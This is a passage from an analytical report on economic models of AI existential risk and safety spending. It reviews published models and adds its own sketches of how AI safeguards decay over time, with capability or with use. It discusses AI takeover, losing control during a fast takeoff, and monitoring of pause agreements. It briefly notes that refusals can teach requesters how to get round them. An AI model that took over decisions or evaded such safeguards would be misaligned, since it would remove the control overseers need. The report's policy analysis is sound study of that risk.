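| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This value rises from 6 today to 10 only when consumption is about 55 times today's level. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.6. In this case wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so growth can add less than 1 to it.

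Jones's second model runs over time, but the risk occurs only once. When AI is adopted, it either kills everyone, with some probability, or is safe forever. The table shows the highest probability of extinction worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, or if it immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
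|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises wellbeing from 6 to 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, this gain would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year provides half of that gain after discounting, so the highest justifiable risk is 7.1 percent.

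"Longer lives" means that AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent. The value of longer lives has no ceiling, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first before discounting. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 percent and raises the present value of a steady stream of wellbeing by a third. By Jones's formula, longer lives with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent when γ = 2, which is nearly all of the 29 percent in the table.

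Giving more weight to the future can either raise or lower the acceptable level of risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate until later generations count almost fully, the acceptable risk of pursuing infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if it does. Part of that rise comes from population growth, since fewer deaths mean more people to count.

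In both models the catastrophe is permanent, and neither model includes safeguards. Jones acknowledges that spending on safety might lower the risk, and that it might be best to delay AI until the risk is lower.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on safety, counting only people who are alive now. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the Covid-19 pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response.

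In the model, people divide their income y between consumption and safety spending x for one period. At the end of it, either everyone dies, with probability R(x), or the danger is over. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − R(x)) × βV

where V is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts it to the present. They should spend until the last dollar costs as much in lost enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life, which is the condition u′(c) = −R′(x) × βV.

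In the baseline, the period is ten years, γ is 2, and the risk of extinction without any spending is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two thirds of the removable risk (1 − 0.5^1.58) and leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction.

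| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Period of 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

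Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The starting risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed starting risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

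These spending shares seem too high for the value of life they assume. In the baseline, ten years of spending costs about $134,000 per person at current US income. It lowers the chance of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation counts the safety gained from ten years of spending and values people's remaining lives in years of consumption, but it compares that benefit with the cost of only one year.

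If all ten years of spending count as a cost, the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline is zero, and it stays at zero until the starting risk reaches about 2.4 percent. The best share rises to 8.3 percent at a starting risk of 5 percent and to 15.8 percent at a starting risk of 10 percent. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Jones's case for heavy spending therefore holds at the risk those researchers report, but not at the lower risk the paper presents as cautious.

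In this model, society spends on safety for one period only. After that the danger has passed, so people consume their whole income and no safeguards need renewing. Safeguards can't decay within the period either, because only total spending matters. A test that a laboratory builds in year one is worth as much at the end of the decade as one it builds in year nine. If the danger came back every decade and the old safeguards had worn out, society would have to keep spending. Surviving the first decade would also be worth somewhat less, because more such decades would follow.

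### Adopting slowly while society learns

The gamble in Jones's models can't be reversed, but society can change course with many technologies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors that can each adopt a productive new technology. People might misuse it, and society learns about that danger over time. The best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning it starts slowly and then speeds up.

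Waiting helps because each year without an incident makes a hidden danger less likely. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of carrying such a danger, which, if it exists, has a 10 percent chance of coming to light each year. After ten years without an incident, the chance that the danger exists falls to about 8 percent, and after twenty years to about 3 percent. Sectors where an accident would do little harm can reasonably adopt the technology first, while hospitals or power grids wait.

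Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement also means more harm when something goes wrong. Businesses that don't bear all of this damage will not follow the best adoption path on their own. A single rule for every sector helps, but it generally can't fully correct the problem.

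The harm in this model may be hard to undo, but it isn't an extinction that ends the economy. According to Jones, an earlier version showed that delay can be best if the costs are somewhat irreversible. Protection comes from delay and regulation, so the model has no yearly safety budget and no stock of safeguards that could decay.

This kind of learning works well when the danger is unknown but fixed, as in the example. If safeguards are eroding, the danger in year eleven is greater than in years one to ten, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety. A regulator who relied on that record could speed up adoption just as the safeguards were failing.

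### A hazard that mounts with growth

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, is the closest of these works to a model of gradual change. They consider an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, and they multiply out the steps that lead from there to extinction:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change. If each is 50 percent, p(doom) is about 19 percent.

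They then compare a world without a takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI runs the economy and consumption grows by 30 percent. In their preferred case, where γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent, a planner acting for humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. Certain extinction would be acceptable only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

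They also let the hazard rate shift smoothly. An AI that runs a fast-growing economy may cause side effects that nobody foresaw, such as pollution, new weapons, or people losing any meaningful control over their lives. Growiec and Prettner start from a formula in which consumption raises the hazard and "safety goods" lower it. In the related work of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, a society that notices the danger pays to bring it down again. But an AI whose values were fixed before anyone noticed might do nothing, so Growiec and Prettner set the safety goods to zero and try two versions of the hazard rate:

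- In one, it rises with the logarithm of consumption, without limit. Extinction is then certain eventually, and they conclude that the planner should never accept this future. (The note to their results is more exact: the planner refuses unless the link between consumption and danger is extremely close to zero.)
- In the other, it rises towards a ceiling. The planner accepts a ceiling of at most 0.009 percent a year, or about 1 in 11,000.

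These limits depend heavily on how the researchers measure consumption. They set wellbeing to zero at a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. The number looks like a yearly income in dollars, with subsistence at one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, people who consume that much already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible wellbeing, so even explosive growth would add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. Using Jones's value and leaving everything else unchanged raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, and the acceptable ceiling on the yearly hazard to about 0.5 percent.

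The same choice means that the hazard with a ceiling hardly rises. At a consumption of 47,000, it starts at 90 percent of its ceiling and passes 99 percent within three years. The version meant to be milder is therefore close to a constant hazard, and only the unlimited version tests the effect of a slowly worsening hazard.

Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what safety is worth are less sensitive to this choice. With γ = 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life would lower that to about 80 percent. These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound, because with the economy growing by 30 percent a year, people who gave up 87.5 percent would return to today's consumption in about seven years. The planner would give up almost all consumption to remove the unlimited mounting hazard.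 Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

The catastrophe is again absorbing, meaning it is permanent once it occurs. Safety requires spending every year indefinitely, rather than for a single decade as in Jones, but protection is complete for as long as people pay. Safeguards do not weaken in either version of the mounting hazard.

### A race in which firms choose once

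A planner who acts for humanity can stop when the danger gets too high, but competing companies may not. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.) Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of those resources go into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

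When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose two firms are racing and AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing doom. The winner gains 100 if AGI goes well, and each firm loses 150 if it doesn't. The expected value of winning is then 50 − 75, or −25. A firm that drops out while its rival continues can expect −75, while one that stays in with an even chance of winning can expect −50. Both firms therefore stay in, although both would be better off at zero if neither raced.

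Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because some of them go into safety, so restricting access to computing power could raise the risk. A credible promise by one firm to go slowly can lead others to slow down, as can a cautious public project.

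*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) groups this model with static games, in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions. No time passes after a firm sets its safety effort, so the effort cannot decay or need renewal. The paper's own model adds a delay between developing a capability and releasing it, when the capability starts to generate profit and risk.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms over time. Either firm can stop for good at any moment, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, then under the paper's assumptions both stop no later than the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further equals the hazard rate. This is Jones's condition if a year of life is worth only one year of income. If progress adds 10 percent a year to profits, such a firm accepts a hazard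 rate of up to 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for Jones's average American. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh assume step hazard but no state hazard, so only developing the technology is dangerous. In their model, the existing technology stays safe forever once the firms stop developing it, so any later erosion of safeguards would not affect the result.

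### The case for a single catastrophe, and what it leaves out

| Model | Is the catastrophe absorbing? | How safety enters | Can protection decay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, growth against extinction | Yes | It doesn't | No |
| Jones, safety spending | Yes | Expense for one period | No |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | No, but harm may be hard to undo | Delay and regulation | No |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Yes | Expense every year, for ever | No |
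| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes | Share of resources, chosen once | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes | Stopping | No |

None of these models includes a stock of safeguards that builds up and wears down. In Gan's models, covered in the next section, safety knowledge can accumulate.

Simplicity is a good reason to start with one catastrophe. Jones wanted to show the economic forces at work and did not claim to give an exact answer. Growiec and Prettner wanted a tractable framework, and they expected that letting growth rates vary over time would complicate it without changing the main insights. A constant hazard rate is especially convenient because it works exactly like a higher discount rate. Adding a constant extinction hazard of 1 percent a year to a 3 percent discount rate gives the same result as discounting at 4 percent. If the hazard rate rises as safeguards weaken, the modeller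 has to track it year by year instead.

Another defence is that extinction would be so large a loss that lesser harms hardly matter. Growiec and Prettner, for example, leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and argue that including them would only strengthen their conclusion. By Jones's numbers, remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so a 1 percent risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 1.8 years of consumption, or 4.5 percent a year for forty years before discounting. An income loss of 0.1 percent, like the one from soil erosion, is negligible next to that. But DICE's loss of 3.1 percent at 3 °C of warming would be equivalent to an extinction risk of about 0.7 percent. If AI caused lasting losses of that size, leaving them out would be a serious omission unless the extinction risk was at least several percent.

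The main objection to a model with one final event and a fixed risk is that it can't show how protection is lost. It gives a total for safety spending but not how to divide that total between maintaining old safeguards and building new ones. It also leaves out partial failures, which in practice often prompt repairs. A government that took Jones's ten-year budget literally would stop paying for monitoring in year eleven, even though the AI systems were still running.

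Jones's first model can show how much this matters if the hazard rate starts at the same 1 percent but doubles every twenty years as safeguards weaken. The stopping rule is the same, except that it uses the current hazard rate instead of a constant one. With γ = 1, the society should now stop after about 10 years instead of 40, when it is less than three times as rich instead of 55 times. With γ = 2, it should stop after 3.4 years instead of 4.5. Erosion makes little difference to a cautious planner, who stops before safeguards have weakened much, but it matters much more to a society that runs the AI for decades, whether because it values growth highly or because competing firms can't agree to stop.

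## Adding decay to the stock of AI safety knowledge

The last calculation relied on an unexplained assumption that the hazard rate doubles every twenty years. A model that includes a stock of safeguards can derive such a rise from how fast people build protection and how fast it decays. The extra term is short, and it changes estimates for the next century much more than those for the next decade.

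### A stock that fills and drains

As before, a safeguard stock *S* lowers an unprotected hazard rate *h* to *h* × e^(−*S*). If safety work adds *a* units a year and nothing is lost, *S* grows linearly and the hazard rate falls towards zero. With *a* = 0.2, the hazard rate halves about every three and a half years.

Now let the stock lose a fraction δ of itself each year:

dS/dt = a − δS

A small stock has little to lose, so at first it grows at almost the full rate. The yearly loss grows with the stock until it equals a, and S then stays at a/δ. From that point all safety work goes into replacing what decays, and the hazard rate stays at h × e^(−a/δ), which is never zero. Starting from nothing, the stock after t years is

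S = (a/δ) × (1 − e^(−δt))

The table applies this to an invented case with an unprotected hazard rate of 2 percent a year and a = 0.2. The last three columns give the chance of a catastrophe within each period.

| Decay rate | Stock levels off at | Lasting hazard rate | 10 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Falls to zero | 8.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% a year | 4 | 0.037% a year | 9.0% | 13.5% | 18.3% |
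| 20% a year | 1 | 0.74% a year | 11.0% | 34.1% | 78.1% |
| No safety work | 0 | 2% a year | 18.1% | 63.2% | 98.2% |

Without decay, the cumulative hazard can never exceed 0.02 ÷ 0.2, or 0.1, and 86 percent of that accumulates in the first ten years. A 50-year risk estimate is therefore the same as a 200-year one. With decay, the danger never goes away, so every extra century adds to the total. As long as safety work continues, extending the horizon beyond the first few decades matters only if there is decay.

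The decay rate is also hard to detect early on. Over ten years, the difference between no decay and decay of 20 percent a year is less than three percentage points, in a probability that nobody can observe directly. Over 200 years, the difference is 69 points.

In the long run, safety work (a) and the decay rate (δ) affect the hazard rate only through the ratio a/δ, and the hazard rate falls exponentially as that ratio rises. At a decay rate of 5 percent, doubling safety work raises the stock from 4 to 8 and cuts the long-run hazard rate from about 1 in 2,700 a year to about 1 in 149,000. At a decay rate of 20 percent, the same doubling only cuts it from 1 in 136 to 1 in 370. Making safeguards last longer can be as valuable as adding more of them, because halving the decay rate has the same long-run effect as doubling the work.

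Decay also raises the risk after safety work stops. Suppose a society follows a ten-year budget like Jones's, doing 0.2 a year and then stopping, but the danger continues. The chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 18 percent if knowledge lasts and 41 percent if it decays by 5 percent a year. With decay, the hazard rate is also rising back toward 2 percent.

### When the danger keeps growing

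The unprotected hazard rate is constant in these examples, but more capable AI is probably more dangerous. Suppose the rate starts at the same 2 percent and grows by 5 percent a year. Without decay, the hazard rate after protection still falls, because S rises by 0.2 a year while the logarithm of the unprotected rate rises by only 0.05. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 12.5 percent.

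With a decay rate of 5 percent, S cannot exceed 4, while the danger has no limit. The hazard rate falls to 0.4 percent over the first 28 years, so an official reviewing the programme in year 28 would see nearly three decades of steady improvement. The rate then rises, returning to 2 percent around year 78. The chance of a catastrophe is 26 percent by year 50 and 75 percent by year 100.

This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the stock loses a fraction of itself each year. If it lost a fixed 0.05 a year instead, it would grow by 0.15 a year for ever. With a constant danger, the chance of a catastrophe would then be 12.5 percent, the same as with lasting knowledge and a danger that grows by 5 percent. A fractional loss seems more plausible for knowledge, since a laboratory with twice as many tests and tools has about twice as many that can go out of date, but the ceiling on S results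 from this assumption alone.

The other assumption is that safety work never increases. To hold the hazard rate steady while the danger grows at a rate g, people have to add g + δS to the stock each year. In the example, this amount rises by only 0.0025 a year, so an exponentially growing danger requires work that grows only linearly, provided each unit of protection stays equally hard to produce. The next section covers whether anyone would do the extra work.

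### Decay during a fast takeoff

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests decay over a far shorter period. Its scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between those milestones. At full speed the rise takes 18 months, during which one laboratory devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

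The main inputs are judgments, not estimates from data, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI. The project puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 percent at full speed, and at about 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk. Gan treats the second figure as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that effect. A month of research at the usual 5 percent share has to add 0.086 to S. Twelve such months add 1.03, which cuts the later cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The hazard during the pause adds 0.02, bringing the total to 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of losing control. A different reading of the 40 percent would give a different productivity.

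The baseline has no decay. One variant makes knowledge lose value as capability rises:

dS/dt = safety learning − δ × pace × S

The pace is how fast F is rising, and δ is ln 2, so half of the stock that exists at the start is left when F reaches 1. Knowledge can be lost this way when, for example, a method for inspecting today's models reveals less about their successors. With decay, the stock at the end of the 18 months is about 0.94 instead of 1.55, and the chance of a catastrophe is 87 percent instead of 75 percent.

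Losing half of the early knowledge raises the probability by only twelve points, from 75 to 87 percent, because a probability that high has little room to rise. Cumulative hazard rises by 49 percent. The paper also uses a lower starting probability of 25 percent, which the same proportional increase in hazard would raise to 35 percent.

The rise also depends on keeping each model's raw danger at its baseline value, which Gan fitted to a total risk of 75 percent without decay. But whoever judged the risk to be 75 percent may already have expected some safety methods to stop working, so adding decay to a model fitted to that judgment may count the same pessimism twice. If so, the modeller should lower the raw danger to keep the total at 75 percent. Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings and deadlines does this, and the raw hazard rate from operating the final model then falls from 2.82 to about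 1.5 a month.

### The same rule, with less protection

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* then examines which rule a regulator should commit to before learning how safety knowledge behaves. Each rule fixes the laboratory's three shares for the whole takeoff. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received during a full-speed takeoff. The rules are tested on 13 versions of the technology, one of which adds only the decay described above. A rule's *regret* is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the rule that would be best if the regulator knew the version in advance.

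If customers can use all the computing power that becomes available when the takeoff ends, the chosen rule gives 14.5 percent of computing power to safety and takes all of the increase from customers, and its regret under decay is zero. If customers can't use the extra power, the rule gives 14 percent to safety and takes the increase from capability research, and its regret is 0.12 percentage points. Decay therefore hardly changes which rule is best.

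This is probably because the limit on lost services determines how much safety research the regulator chooses. More research lowers the danger whether or not knowledge decays, so the regulator chooses as much as the limit allows, and decay doesn't change how much service customers lose for a given amount of research. In a version where safety research also speeds up capability, that loss does change, and the regret is about 5 points.

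However, the same rule protects people less when knowledge decays. With lasting knowledge, the first of these rules cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, a 37 percent reduction in cumulative hazard. With decay, it cuts the chance from 87 to 77 percent, a 29 percent reduction in cumulative hazard. A regulator who ignores decay could therefore choose the right rule but badly overestimate how much it reduces the risk.

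Rules with constant shares can't show whether decay should change the timing of safety work. In the baseline, the best flexible rule that customers pay for starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and then reduces that share, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows. Decay weakens that argument, since early knowledge must last through more capability growth before the most dangerous months. But a formula in the paper's appendix implies that this much decay wouldn't reverse the pattern unless safety research also became more productive as models improved.

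The assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff matters more than decay. Two variants without decay let the hazard from operating the final model continue afterwards. At full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 95.6 percent if the hazard continues at a quarter of its final rate, and 99.98 percent if it continues at the full rate. These figures stay below 100 percent only because knowledge keeps growing forever after the takeoff and drives the hazard rate towards zero.

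Decay per month would change that, but decay per unit of capability wouldn't, because capability has stopped rising by then. At the usual safety share, if 1 percent of the stock were lost each month, the final model's hazard would settle at about 0.6 percent a year. If 2 percent were lost each month, the chance of catastrophe would be 37 percent every year. The final model in this scenario is so dangerous that a small difference in the decay rate, which is unknown, determines whether the risk is tolerable or disaster is almost certain.

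### What a regulator can promise

Gan's paper on ceilings and deadlines considers a regulator who promises that the hazard rate will never exceed 0.0492 a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The second promise represents the threat that a rival would overtake a slower country. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, so it can be sure of keeping both promises only if they hold at the lowest productivity that nobody can rule out.

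If safety research is too unproductive, no rule can bring the final model's hazard rate down to the ceiling. In the baseline, that model's raw hazard rate is 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. At the fitted productivity, the laboratory could add 0.236 a month to S by putting all its computing power into safety research. It has at most 30 months, so productivity must be at least 4.05 ÷ (0.236 × 30), or 57 percent, of the fitted value.

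Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises at 69 percent. The laboratory works only on safety for the first year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so research that would have taken half of its computing power a year earlier now takes an eighth, and safety research gets the rest.

The plan relies on safety knowledge from the first year still working on the last model. If half of that knowledge is lost by then, the plan needs 107 percent of the fitted productivity, even after Gan lowers the raw danger to keep full-speed risk at 75 percent. The minimum productivity that any rule needs falls to 49 percent, partly because of that adjustment and partly because its calculation ignores decay. Nobody knows whether another plan could keep both promises between 49 and 107 percent. Without decay, that uncertain range is only 57 to 69 percent.

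Most other rules lose some of their benefit too. The table gives Gan's results for rules that may delay AI by up to a year, again with full-speed risk held at 75 percent.

| Rule | Fall in risk if knowledge lasts | Fall in risk if half is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for safety and customers | 58.6 points | 47.2 points |
| Year's pause, research power moved to safety | 54.8 points | 41.9 points |
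| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 29.1 points | 21.3 points |
| Year's pause, all power to customers | 12.3 points | 9.5 points |
| Ceiling on the hazard rate | 10.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Only older models may do AI research | 6.8 points | −0.1 points |

The last two rules slightly increase risk under decay. They delay AI mostly near the end of the takeoff, when each additional month is spent with a more dangerous model, and with less protection the delay now adds more risk than it removes.

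Decay on its own has little effect on when to pause. In a separate comparison, the laboratory pauses for a year, moves its research power to safety and then repeats the full-speed path. Starting the pause at once lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent if knowledge lasts and to 31 percent if half is lost. If half is lost, the best start is two months later, but waiting lowers the risk by only 0.03 points. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research also becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. The best start is then month 9, which leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30.

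A ceiling on the hazard rate can rule out early pauses. In that last version, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the rate from exceeding it. Knowledge from an earlier pause would fade too much to protect the final models, and a later pause would come after the rate had passed the ceiling. At the original ceiling, no one-year pause of this kind works.

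### Decay by time, capability or use

In the first model, knowledge decays with each year that passes, whereas in Gan's variant it decays with each unit of capability gained, so the loss per month depends on how fast AI is improving. Capability reaches about one half in month 15 and then doubles in three months. An initial stock of knowledge would lose 29 percent over the first 15 months, or roughly 2 percent a month, and 30 percent of what remained over the last three, or 11 percent a month. A monthly rate measured during the first year would therefore badly underestimate the later decay.

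Decay could also depend on use, as it does with antibiotics. Each time a model refuses a dangerous request, the person asking may learn something about getting round the refusal. Each run of a secret test gives somebody a chance to leak it. To include this effect, a modeller would replace δS with δ × use × S. Reducing use can sometimes restore an antibiotic's effectiveness, but it can't make a leaked test secret again.

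These clocks can look identical while AI development proceeds normally, but they imply different amounts of decay during a pause. Suppose a laboratory has a stock of 2, does no new safety work, and would lose 20 percent of the stock in a normal year, whatever the cause. Instead, it pauses development for a year, and customers use the existing model twice as much because they have access to more computing power.

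| Cause of decay | Stock after a normal year | Stock after a year's pause | Hazard rate of the paused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.6 | 1.6 | Up 49% |
| Capability | 1.6 | 2.0 | Unchanged |
| Use | 1.6 | 1.28 | Up 105% |

In Gan's form, the stock of safety knowledge does not decay during a pause. Every month of safety work adds its full amount, so the laboratory can build up as large a stock as it has time for. When capability starts rising again, the stock loses the same fraction however slowly the laboratory proceeds.

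If time causes the decay, safety work during a pause has to replace lost knowledge as well as add new knowledge. The stock levels off at a/δ, after which a longer pause brings no further protection while the existing model remains in use. If use causes the decay, the laboratory would have to restrict access to the current model as well as stop training new ones, rather than give all its computing power to customers during the pause.

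Some safeguards, such as an agreement to pause AI development, may erode even while safety knowledge grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that pause together and whose safety knowledge grows without decay. Their computing power also grows, so the time a country would need to catch up by secretly resuming development falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Safety research that both countries carry out and verify delays this point to 25.5 months.

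The relevant capability may also be that of attackers. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model an arms race between attackers and defenders who both use AI. In their model, detection depreciates because defenders have to rebuild it each time attackers become more capable. Structural prevention lasts longer, and completely removing a dangerous function from a system protects against attackers of any capability. If attackers keep improving while one laboratory pauses, its detection tools keep losing value even though its own models have not changed. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, describe their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem.

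Their distinction is a reason not to describe all safeguards with one average decay rate. Suppose the danger is again a constant 2 percent a year, and that half of the safety work goes into protection that lasts and half into protection that decays by 20 percent a year. New work then decays at an average of 10 percent a year. A model that applied that average to all safeguards would give a 47 percent chance of a catastrophe over 200 years. Tracking the two stocks separately gives 13.5 percent, because the lasting half keeps accumulating after the other half has levelled off.

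### Crossing capability with safeguards

Climate researchers cross scenarios for society with levels of warming, and the same design can separate the effects of faster AI progress from those of weaker safeguards. The grid below is this report's own sketch. Its numbers are invented, and its cells are scenarios, not forecasts.

In every cell, the unprotected hazard rate starts at 2 percent a year, the stock starts at zero and safety work adds 0.2 a year. Capability then follows one of three paths. It halts, or it rises so that the unprotected hazard rate doubles every 20 years, or every 10. Safeguards follow one of four:

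- They last.
- They lose 5 percent a year.
- They lose 39 percent each time the unprotected hazard rate doubles, which works out to 5 percent a year on the fastest capability path and 2.5 percent on the middle one.
- They lose 5 percent a year, and safety work stops after ten years.

| Chance of a catastrophe in 50 years | Capability halts | Danger doubles every 20 years | Danger doubles every 10 years |
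|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards last | 9.5% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Decay with time | 13.5% | 20.5% | 37.7% |
| Decay with capability | 9.5% | 14.4% | 37.7% |
| Decay with time, work stops | 41.0% | 79.8% | 99.7% |

Compared with the top left, the fastest capability path alone adds 5 points and decay with time alone adds 4, but the two together add 28. An analyst who studied each separately and added the results would get 9 points and miss most of the increase, because decay limits how far protection can grow, and that limit does the most harm when the danger keeps rising.

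On the fastest path, the chance of a catastrophe in 50 years is 37.7 percent whether knowledge decays with time or with capability, so experience on that path couldn't show which kind of decay is happening. Slowing down reduces the risk more if knowledge decays with capability. On the middle path, the chance is 14.4 percent with that kind of decay and 20.5 percent with decay over time.

Even this comparison makes the middle path look safer than it should, because after 50 years it has reached a lower capability. It takes 100 years to reach the level that the fastest path reaches in 50. By then the chance of a catastrophe is 16 percent if safeguards decay with capability, less than half the 37.7 percent on the fastest path. If safeguards decay with time, the chance is 41 percent, slightly higher than on the fastest path. The grid counts only state hazard, the danger of having a model in use.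 Enough step hazard could reverse this last result, because the slower path reaches each new level with a larger stock of safety knowledge. Whether slowing AI development makes it safer can therefore depend on what causes safeguards to decay, even when the decay rate measured so far is the same.

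## Whether repair keeps up with decay

Most of the examples so far assume that safety work continues at a fixed rate or stops. Real institutions also look for faults and respond to them, which can reverse a forecast. For example, the sinking of the five-metre dike cost about eleven times as much if nobody repaired it.

### Repair on a schedule

Suppose protection decays continuously at a rate δ and inspectors fully restore it every n years. As a share of full strength, it then averages

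(1 − e^(−δn)) ÷ (δn)

The table uses a decay rate of 10 percent a year. Its hazard rates are based on a danger of 2 percent a year without protection and a safeguard stock of 4 at full strength.

| Time between inspections | Average protection | Average hazard rate | Hazard rate just before inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 0.045% a year | 0.054% a year |
| 5 years | 79% | 0.095% a year | 0.18% a year |
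| 10 years | 63% | 0.20% a year | 0.46% a year |

Inspecting every ten years instead of every year lowers average protection by a third but makes the average hazard rate four and a half times as high. The hazard rate rises exponentially as protection falls, so most of the harm occurs in the poorly protected years just before an inspection.

The quality of repairs matters as well as their timing. If inspectors come every five years but restore only half of what is missing, protection eventually averages 56 percent, which is worse than full repair every ten years.

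The formula treats the repair schedule as fixed, but keeping to it depends on money and attention. One economic theory predicts that societies will spend more on safety as they get richer, while research on industrial accidents describes organisations that spend less on it as their safety record improves.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The economic argument comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky production methods. The hazard rate is

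h₀ × A^α × x^β

where h₀ is a constant. Better technology raises the danger (α is positive), and giving up consumption lowers it, with diminishing returns (β is greater than 1). Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. In this model, that takes three conditions:

- **Safety must be able to outpace danger, so β must exceed α.** Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves. The hazard rate doubles because of the technology and falls to a quarter because of the safety spending, so overall it halves.
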